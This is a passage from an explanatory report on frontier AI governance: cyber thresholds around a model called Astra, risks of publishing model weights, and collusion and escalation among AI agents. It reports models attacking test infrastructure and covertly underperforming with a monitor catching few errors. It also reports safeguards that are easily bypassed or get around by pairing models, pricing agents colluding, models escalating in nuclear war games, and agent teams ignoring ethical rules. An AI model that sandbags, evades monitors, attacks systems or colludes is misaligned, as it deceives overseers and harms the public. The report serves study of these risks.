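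The company also had to consider harm that the model might start on its own. In a simulation of the evaluation that had gone wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### How the case meets the conditions

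One company held Astra on its own servers and could decide who used it and with which tools. In the expert tests, Astra could direct up to 64 subordinate agents, so OpenAI's results reflect the model together with its tools. That combination is still bounded enough for a tester to specify and examine.

The advance indicator was also strong, because a working attack in a laboratory is almost an example of the harm itself and so is better evidence than a multiple-choice score. But the tests quickly become too easy. OpenAI retired the ones it had used to identify High cyber ability because models had reached the top of the scale, and anyone who relies on this method has to keep replacing the tests.

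OpenAI set the threshold long before Astra and did not change it when the model arrived. The wording still left room for argument, since "many" is not a specific number and Irregular's results show how much depends on what counts as hardened. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited those results and waited, but OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation.

The accepted level of risk was much less clear. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, had objected that the framework set no level of assurance and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. The framework did require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. When the halt requirement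 applied, OpenAI defined new security requirements over a few weeks and let work continue wherever they were met. This arguably complied with the framework, since the halt applied only until the safeguards were specified, but OpenAI was writing the standard during the same weeks in which it had to meet it.

The case is weakest on having an independent gatekeeper, because the decision to release the model stayed with OpenAI, which would earn money from it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders supplied evidence. Four private firms tried to bypass the safeguards and found no method that met the criteria for a serious bypass, and the UK's AI Security Institute examined how well people could monitor the model. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

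To its credit, OpenAI declared a threshold crossed when doing so was against its interests. This is evidence that a developer can apply its own rule honestly, but only weak evidence that developers generally will, because a company that quietly treats a doubtful result as a pass leaves no comparable record to examine.

The hold partly worked. OpenAI controlled the weights, so it could stop runs and withhold functions, and it can still withdraw access after release. A checkpoint placed only at release can come too late, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm occurred during a test. For sufficiently capable models, measuring I(m) is itself dangerous and needs safeguards first. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes controls on research and internal use as well as release.

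### Why negotiators favour checkpoints

Thresholds require little of most governments that endorse them, because they apply to a small number of companies, nearly all of which are based abroad from the point of view of most signatories. A rule about labour markets or political power would affect every signatory's domestic affairs.

A threshold is also conditional, which helps rivals negotiate because they can sign the same text while disagreeing about when a model will reach the threshold. Someone who expects no model to reach it for twenty years gives up nothing by agreeing, while someone who expects it next year gains a commitment that would soon apply.

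To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, an evaluator needs the model, a test and a secure place to run it. Two governments can agree on whether a model broke into a browser even if they disagree about what a fair economy looks like or how much power a state should have.

Low cost is a more doubtful explanation. Casper and Mindermann describe agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn as an area of mutual interest that serves "every party at little to no competitive cost". They include thresholds in their policy note as something to study, for example practical limits for unacceptable biological and chemical risk. Obeying a threshold may cost more than studying one. OpenAI reported that new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored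 activity.

A developer that takes on such burdens alone may fall behind. OpenAI has since made this argument itself, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a weak source because it is an AI-assisted summary. OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards at shared thresholds, but left open where the first threshold should lie. Developers have a mutual interest in a common threshold because it binds their competitors too. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are weaker because each company sets its own thresholds.

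### Reservations, and what an imperfect threshold can do

The scientific documents express less confidence in checkpoints than the popularity of checkpoints suggests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without being caught when testers push it to. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught under 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and nobody has shown that it hid any ability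 in the real assessments.

This weakness affects only findings that a model lacks an ability. A model can hide an ability but cannot fake a working attack, so the finding that Astra is Critical in cyber stands. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra remains below the High line for speeding up AI research calls for more caution. A threshold system depends on such negative findings because they allow a developer to go on.

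Setting the threshold is also hard because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. A laboratory can produce some of the missing evidence about cyberattacks in days. But evidence about what the same scientists call systemic risks, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy, comes from society at large, may take years to emerge, and can seldom be traced to one model.

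Both groups of scientists look beyond a single test. Casper and Mindermann organise their agenda around defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three, but independence is difficult to achieve. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biological requests separately from the classifiers that scan its answers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests. Casper and Mindermann also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may leave human operators unable to verify the oversight.

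Even if the layers are independent, the calculation applies only when there is an attack to intercept. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, it sends no request that a classifier should block, and the model does what its developer intended. Adding more refusals, monitors or account bans therefore makes no difference. Of the layers in the Singapore agenda, only societal resilience might help.

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and reply that an imperfect line still provides time and information. The Astra case supports them, because its benefits did not require an exact line. OpenAI had 27 days between the first warning and the release to tighten its controls, and the public learned about the danger before the model was available. The makers of the affected software received reports of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first.

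Clymer and colleagues, who work at Chinese and Western institutions, take the argument further and call their own thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several jurisdictions. One is the point at which an AI company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. No test of a single model can measure that, but a company could track it through staff surveys and the share of code that agents write. Clymer and colleagues use the threshold as a deadline and recommend which safeguards should be ready by the time a company reaches it.

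A late warning also leaves little time to act before a deadline. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, but Astra's developer had less than four weeks between its first public doubt and the release. That was enough time to tighten access and monitoring at one company. Preparing power grids, hospitals or governments would require a threshold set well below the point of danger, and an indicator accurate enough to show how far away that point still is.

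## The spread of open-weight models

OpenAI could tighten access to Astra in a few weeks because the model ran only on servers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, gives up that option.

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access on which a developer can keep a model entirely private, offer it through an app, let programmers send it requests through an interface, let customers train it further through that interface, or put the weights online. Some developers also publish the training data and code. Most models called "open source" come without these, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term. Releasing the weights is the large step for safety because it is the first one a developer cannot reverse.

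### What publication changes

Nobody can recall published weights. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it elsewhere. A developer that discovers a flaw in a published model can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw.

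Most safeguards depend on the developer's servers, including the classifiers that scan a closed model's answers, account monitoring and the power to ban users. They don't apply when people download a model's weights and run it themselves. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but users who have the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

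The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models, a case that Casper and Mindermann cite as a success for monitoring. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer could not have monitored what they did with it.

A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get a more capable model than the public can download, possibly without any of the precautions developers take before releasing weights.

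### Which shared measures still work

Publication affects the shared measures very unevenly:

| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Can give the developer a reason to keep the weights private | Can only tell defenders what to expect |
| Thresholds | Can block the release | Have nothing left to hold back |
| Safety frameworks | Can set conditions for publishing weights | Affect only the developer's next model |
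| Outside evaluation | Can inform the decision, if the developer grants access | Becomes easier, because evaluators need no permission |
| Safety cases | Must assume that some users will remove the safeguards | Can show a mistake but not undo it |
| Incident reporting | Covers accidents during development | Relies on victims and investigators, since the developer sees little |
| Research on verification | Could help to prove that a developer kept its promises | Has little hold on private copies |
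| Societal resilience | Can use the time before release to prepare | Keeps working |

Outside evaluation is the only shared measure that clearly improves when a model's weights are open. Researchers can examine the model for as long as they like, and the developer cannot choose who examines it. But their findings come too late to affect the release.

Verification is less effective because it depends on monitoring computer hardware. The mechanisms that Casper and Mindermann want to develop would let a data centre prove who is running what, where and on how much hardware. They could in principle reveal a large operation that uses a published model, but not someone running such a model on a home computer. Models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year or less, according to a 2025 analysis listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research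 organisation that measures AI progress.

Resilience does not depend on a model's developer, so it can still work after the model's weights are published. Faster delivery of security fixes is one example. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports an October 2026 result in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, even though no developer can now withdraw GLM-5.3.

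### What the documents ask for

The 2026 Singapore agenda scores 2 for open-weight models on the coverage scale, because it makes them a research priority. Casper and Mindermann list five kinds of work:

- testing a model before release for the worst misuse that deliberate retraining could make possible;
- filtering dangerous material out of the training data;
- finding methods that make a model durably "unlearn" a dangerous ability;
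- building provenance tools, which trace a harmful model to its origin;
- strengthening societal resilience, since prevention may fail once the weights are public.

None of the five is a commitment, but two could become commitments fairly soon. A developer can already retrain a copy of its own model to be harmful and measure the result, although Casper and Mindermann report that few do so and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Developers could also share filters for bioweapon protocols and child sexual abuse material, because they are easy to pass on and no developer gains from having this content in its data. A commitment to durable unlearning is much further away because no method for it exists yet. Provenance tools exist but are easy to evade. Some hide a watermark in the weights, and others examine a model to infer which models it was derived from. Researchers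 don't yet know how well the watermarks survive further training.

To score a 3, the agenda would need a sentence such as "Before publishing weights, developers should test a copy that they have retrained to be harmful, and give the results to their national AI institute."

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also scores 2, though a careful reader could argue for a 1 or a 3. The report gives open-weight models their own section and calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards against misuse a key evidence gap. A strict scorer could give it a 1 because identifying a gap is different from asking someone to close it. The case for a 3 is that the report says developers "should not release models without evaluating risks" if catastrophic harm is to be avoided, and that the evaluation must account for bad actors who retrain the model. This names both an actor and an action, but the report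 disclaims any specific policy recommendation, so the statement is best treated as a conclusion from the evidence. The other options in the section, such as releasing a model to progressively larger groups or giving auditors full access before release, are descriptions of what developers can do.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover the spread of open-weight models only incidentally. The companies' promise not to deploy a model whose risk stays above their threshold also applies to publishing its weights. Some important open-weight developers made this promise, including Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai. Its GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release in June 2026, according to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by some months,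 so on a literal reading the commitments, which cover only frontier models, did not apply to it.

### Filtering, unlearning and worst-case tests

Filtering training data has produced the most encouraging results so far. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data and tested how well the model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject. According to Casper and Mindermann, it was more than ten times as resistant as models that relied on safeguards added after training. This is probably because a safeguard added later suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

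A tenfold gain makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out, since an attacker may have the material, skill and patience to retrain the model. Filtering may also remove useful abilities along with dangerous ones, and a new experiment can require an expensive new training run. The filter has to work on text from much of the web, in many languages, with few misses and few false alarms.

It is also unclear which dangers filtering works well against. O'Brien and colleagues worked on biology, where the hazardous text is fairly distinct from other writing. Cyberattacks are probably harder to filter for, because finding a flaw in software draws on the same knowledge as writing software. Filtering out the knowledge needed to attack a browser might therefore produce a model that programmers would not want to use.

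Unlearning tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model that already has it. Casper and Mindermann report from a 2025 review that, in independent tests, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A step is one adjustment of the weights. Full training runs take many thousands of steps, so this is a low barrier.

OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test before publishing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company retrained copies of the models for harmful purposes and reported that these copies did not reach its High capability thresholds. The procedure is a good example for other developers, but the result may owe a lot to the models' limited ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5,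 which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150.0. A much stronger model might not pass the same test.

The leading open-weight models of 2026 show little sign of strong protection against cyber misuse. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

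### How long a closed model's lead lasts

If open-weight models reliably trail closed ones, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Researchers measure this lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its interval of 148.4 to 159.3 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. Based on the central scores alone, a closed model had passed Kimi K2.6's level about five months earlier.

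AISI tested only cyber abilities. It gave the models 70 separate tasks in four grades of difficulty, from technically educated novice to expert with more than ten years of experience, and allowed five attempts at each. In all four grades, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

Open-weight models lagged further behind on longer attacks. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker model that was also seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It had previously measured a lag of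 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag appeared to be shrinking.

In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months on its own index of cyber abilities, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. This is less alarming than the earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months and makes it harder to claim that the gap is steadily narrowing. It does not establish that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

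The estimates can be applied to Astra's Critical cyber ability, which OpenAI declared on 1 September 2026. If an open-weight model followed after the same delay as in the past, it would arrive on these dates:

| Estimate | Lag | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and Mindermann, July 2026, across capabilities | 3 to 12 months | 1 December 2026 to 1 September 2027 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general index | 4 months | 1 January 2027 |
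| AISI, July 2026, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 1 January to 1 April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | 1 March to 1 April 2027 |

Even the longest of these delays is half of the two years that Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need.

By 1 December 2026, the earliest date in the table, no open-weight model appears to have matched Astra. On that day AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a fair guide to what an open-weight model of the same ability might do. According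 to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI believes that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027, which agrees with most of the table.

In the summer, open models still trailed the strongest closed models at exploiting browser flaws. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's own test. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models in the comparison did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

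The same assessment also shows the risk of relying on the average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it only three months later. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. But an attacker can try many times, so defenses timed for when open models succeed reliably will come too late.

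Such a projection has other weaknesses. It assumes that closed models improve at a similar pace from one release to the next, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026. It also assumes that whoever trains the next matching model will publish it. Developers sometimes withhold their best models. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface, although Alibaba has published the weights of other Qwen models. The theft of a closed model, however, could eliminate the lag immediately. A similar average score also would not prove that an open model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns what a model can do to well-defended systems without help.

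### Applying the five conditions

A threshold works fairly well for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The weights are a bounded object, a file that testers can examine before anyone else has it. Testers can also measure an indicator, I(m), in advance. For a closed model, I(m) describes the model that the developer will run, but for an open-weight model it should describe the most dangerous version that someone could make from m with a realistic amount of retraining.

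Publishing weights also changes the test for acceptable risk. A developer may normally withhold a model until R(m, S) ≤ A, where S includes all its safeguards. Before publishing weights, it can count only the durable safeguards D, which will still work once others have the weights, so the condition becomes R(m, D) ≤ A. If D is nearly empty, as the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest for cyber misuse, a model can be safe enough to sell through an interface but too dangerous to publish.

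No independent gatekeeper decides whether a model's weights are released, although Kimi K3 came closer to having one than most models. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. But the assessment contains only measurements, with no verdict on whether Moonshot should release the weights, and the decision stayed with the company.

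Withholding a model's weights can stop that model from spreading, but it does little to stop the spread of its abilities, because another developer may publish an equivalent. If ten developers could each publish such a model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35%. The ability becomes public as soon as the least cautious developer publishes, so restraint by the other nine can only have delayed its release.

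### The case for openness

Many of the benefits of open weights go to people who could never train a large model themselves, since the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. When weights are published, researchers can study a model and smaller firms can adapt it, for example to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. Bengio and colleagues consider open weights critical for most of the world to take part in developing AI. In his foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw likewise calls "responsible openness" essential for India and the Global South.

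Open weights also benefit safety researchers. AISI warns about their danger but uses them in its own research, because some experiments require access to a model's internal parameters. More people can look for flaws in an open model, though they may not find them. Users benefit too, since no provider can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own machines.

Another argument for open-weight models is that they increase competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and they think this is an exciting time to be a buyer. Open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Openness can also check concentrated power,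 which is a reason to hesitate before restricting it.

The argument that bears most directly on regulation concerns marginal risk, the amount by which a release increases the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In notation:

marginal risk of m = risk with m published − risk with m withheld

If criminals can already download an equally good model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. By this standard, most open-weight releases look fairly harmless, because they are no better than models people already have.

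### The case for restriction

Those who favour restriction reply first that publication is irreversible. AISI describes the publication of a highly capable cyber model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that wrongly withholds a model delays its benefits by some months and can correct the mistake by publishing later, but it cannot undo a wrong decision to publish. When the evidence is uncertain, this difference is a reason to wait, and it grows stronger as models become more dangerous.

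Bengio and colleagues point out that small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 2%, each new open-weight release adds 0.2 percentage points, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.3. Ten releases would all pass, and together they would double the chance to 4%. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, limiting the increase from each one does not limit the total risk.

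A fair baseline for a new open-weight model would be what a malicious user can actually get from the closed models already on sale. Comparing abilities alone, as a defender of openness might, is too generous to the open model, because a closed model comes with monitoring, account bans and a developer who can withdraw it. The comparison should also include price, since an attack that becomes seventy times cheaper may attract people who could not have afforded it before.

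The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the developer that publishes first. The first open-weight model to match Astra would give the public abilities it could not get elsewhere, while a second one released a week later would add very little. A rule could focus on the first release at each new level of ability and exempt most later ones. But every developer has an incentive to claim that another open model already matches its own, and uncertain benchmark scores make that claim easy to defend.

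Casper and Mindermann partly agree with both sides, because they think whether to publish a model's weights depends on the model. In their view, some models could enable serious misuse if published even with safeguards, others could hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed, and others would be dangerous either way.

### Why a binding rule is hard to agree

Regulators have not settled whether to treat open-weight models more strictly or more leniently than other models. Bengio and colleagues describe discussions about whether some open-weight models should face tougher requirements, such as more rigorous tests before release, and whether they should get exemptions, for instance from reporting duties.

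Commercial and national interests probably explain part of the disagreement. The open-weight models that scored highest in the British and American cyber tests in 2026 came from Chinese companies, and the closed models that scored above them were American. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would therefore hurt Chinese developers more at first, and it would protect American companies from cheaper competitors. Even if an American official supported the ban purely for security, a Chinese official could see it as trade policy. Countries without a leading developer have a different concern, which is that a strict rule could leave them renting AI from a few foreign companies that can change the terms.

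Companies also differ in how much a restriction on open weights would hurt them. A developer that sells access to a closed model would lose little, while one that attracts users by publishing weights would lose its main advantage. Some companies do both. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but kept GPT-5 closed, so its interest depends on which models the restriction would cover.

It is also unclear, as Bengio and colleagues note, who should answer for the harm if one company publishes a model, a stranger retrains it and a third person uses the result in an attack. A rule against the original developer is the easiest to enforce because the developer can be identified and located. But it punishes a company that may have intended no harm, and it does nothing about copies already in circulation.

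A rule also needs wide participation to be worthwhile. A country that stops its own developers from publishing gives up the benefits, but its hospitals and power grids remain exposed to models released in other countries. Casper and Mindermann nevertheless see managing open-weight risk as a mutual interest, because the weights spread across borders and no single developer can control them. So far that shared interest has been enough to support a common research agenda, which does not require any government to restrain its own companies.

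## Conflict and collusion among many AI systems

Multi-agent risk is one of the least covered subjects in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mapping. The harm comes from how several systems act on one another, so testers have no single file to examine, unlike when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

The broadest account of the problem is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation would be good for everyone else.

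### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination is a failure between agents that have the same goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers make way for an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Two models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31. Such failures should become rarer as agents communicate better, except where they must act in a split second.

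Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for another, so the term includes overfishing and lawsuits as well as war. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The shared resource survived in only 54% of runs with the best model. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

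Collusion is cooperation at the expense of someone else, such as two shops working together to keep prices high. More capable models may make both conflict and collusion worse, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with what other people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

Seven risk factors make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm |
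|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent that cannot check another's claims may turn down a good deal or start an avoidable fight |
| Network effects | A small change to one agent or connection changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Ruthless agents win more often, so owners keep choosing them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions: in 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million |
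| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make threats that they cannot take back |
| Emergent agency | A group has an ability or a goal that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers divide a task among several agents, or one compromised agent infects the others |

Jones and colleagues (2024) measured a simple form of emergent agency by combining a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. Each model alone produced the requested insecure code less than 3% of the time, while the two together produced it 43% of the time. A developer who tested only the stronger model would have seen its safeguards work and missed the risk from the combination.

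### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began to adopt software that sets prices using data on past prices, competitors and the weather. Assad and colleagues (2020), whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in the two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted the software but not when only one had. A regulator who tested one station's program against a competitor without such software would probably have found nothing wrong.

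Autonomous algorithmic collusion is economists' term for prices rising above the competitive level although no human designed the software to collude. Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced it in simulations with simple learning programs, and Fish and colleagues (2026) have since studied it in language models, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts.

A standard calculation shows why high prices can last without any agreement. Suppose n sellers of the same product share a monopoly profit Π equally in every period. If one of them undercuts the rest, it takes the whole of Π once, and afterwards they all compete and earn nothing. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value a seller puts on a pound of profit in the next period compared with a pound now. Keeping the price high pays if

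(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Collusion is harder to sustain in a crowded market, because two sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 and ten need at least 0.9. Most of the research concerns markets with two sellers, where collusion is easiest to sustain.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds another reason for doubt: real sellers differ, for instance in patience. In a market with two sellers, one with a δ of 0.4 values its half of all future profits at about 0.83Π, less than the Π it could take at once, so it undercuts its competitor, however patient that competitor is. The researchers built a pricing model along these lines and ran a repeated pricing game with agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They also varied how much each agent knew about its competitors' past prices.

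Experiments with identical agents may therefore exaggerate the danger. But the German stations were real businesses, and their margins still rose. If many firms buy their pricing agents from the same few suppliers, the differences between agents, which protect customers, may also shrink.

### An escalation game

Collusion harms outsiders. In a conflict the agents' own principals, the people or organisations they act for, can all lose, even if every agent serves its principal faithfully. Suppose two rival states each let an AI agent handle a border dispute, and each agent can either hold back or escalate. In each cell of this invented example, the first number is the value of the outcome to state A and the second its value to state B:

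| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A escalates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A's agent gets 4 for its state by escalating and 3 by holding back. If B escalates, A's agent gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each agent does better by escalating whatever the other does. Both escalate, and each state gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held back.

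Now suppose a tester examines A's agent alone. The tester fixes B's behaviour and measures how far A's agent falls short of the best result its state could get. The agent gets the best result in both cases, which is 4 if B is peaceful and 1 if B is aggressive, so its shortfall is zero. A test of B's agent also finds no shortfall. Neither agent has lied, disobeyed or misunderstood its instructions.

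A tester could instead penalise any agent that escalates against a peaceful opponent. That would be a sensible test of character, but an agent that never escalated would score 0 against a rival that still did, which would give its government a reason to replace it.

Repetition can help. Suppose the agents meet again and again, value the next round at δ times the present one, and respond to any escalation by escalating forever. Holding back then pays if

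3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3.

Even fairly impatient agents could keep the peace on these terms, but only if there are no accidents. If each agent escalates by mistake in 2% of rounds, the chance of at least one mistake within 20 rounds is about 55%, and one mistake is enough to start a permanent conflict. More forgiving agents would survive some accidents, but a rival could exploit their forgiveness. A known deadline is also dangerous, because in the last round no agent has future cooperation to lose. Each agent can foresee this, so the reason for restraint disappears from the earlier rounds too.

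### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in an experiment that included accidents and deadlines. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which they did not have to follow. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

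No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, models reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides' threats were credible. A few games reached a strategic nuclear attack.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, which changed the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. An evaluator who saw only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated its willingness to use them.

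Twenty-one games are a small sample. The models played the leaders of rival superpowers, one of them inclined to take risks, and a model might treat such a script differently from a real order. Payne's games also do not measure whether human leaders would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

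Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also reduce conflict by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements and judging crises with fewer human errors. Some philosophers argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. In the escalation game, the agents would then get 3 each if they hold back or 1 each if they escalate, so both should hold back. Payne's tournament gives this idea little support, because no agent backed down in its three games between copies either.

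### When a team behaves worse than its members

The escalation game shows that faithful agents can produce a bad result when their principals are rivals. A team of agents with a single owner can also produce one. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, each set in a simulated consultancy or software company. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following the ethical rules that the models' developer had set. Agents with a narrow piece of the work tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

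This weakness may be fairly easy to reduce. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) identifies one likely cause as diffusion of responsibility, which also stops bystanders from helping when many people are watching. In the paper's experiments, a team with one agent appointed as safety lead and a shared document of safety rules behaved about as well as a single agent. The experiments tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and both remedies require someone with authority over the whole team, which no one has when the agents belong to rival firms.

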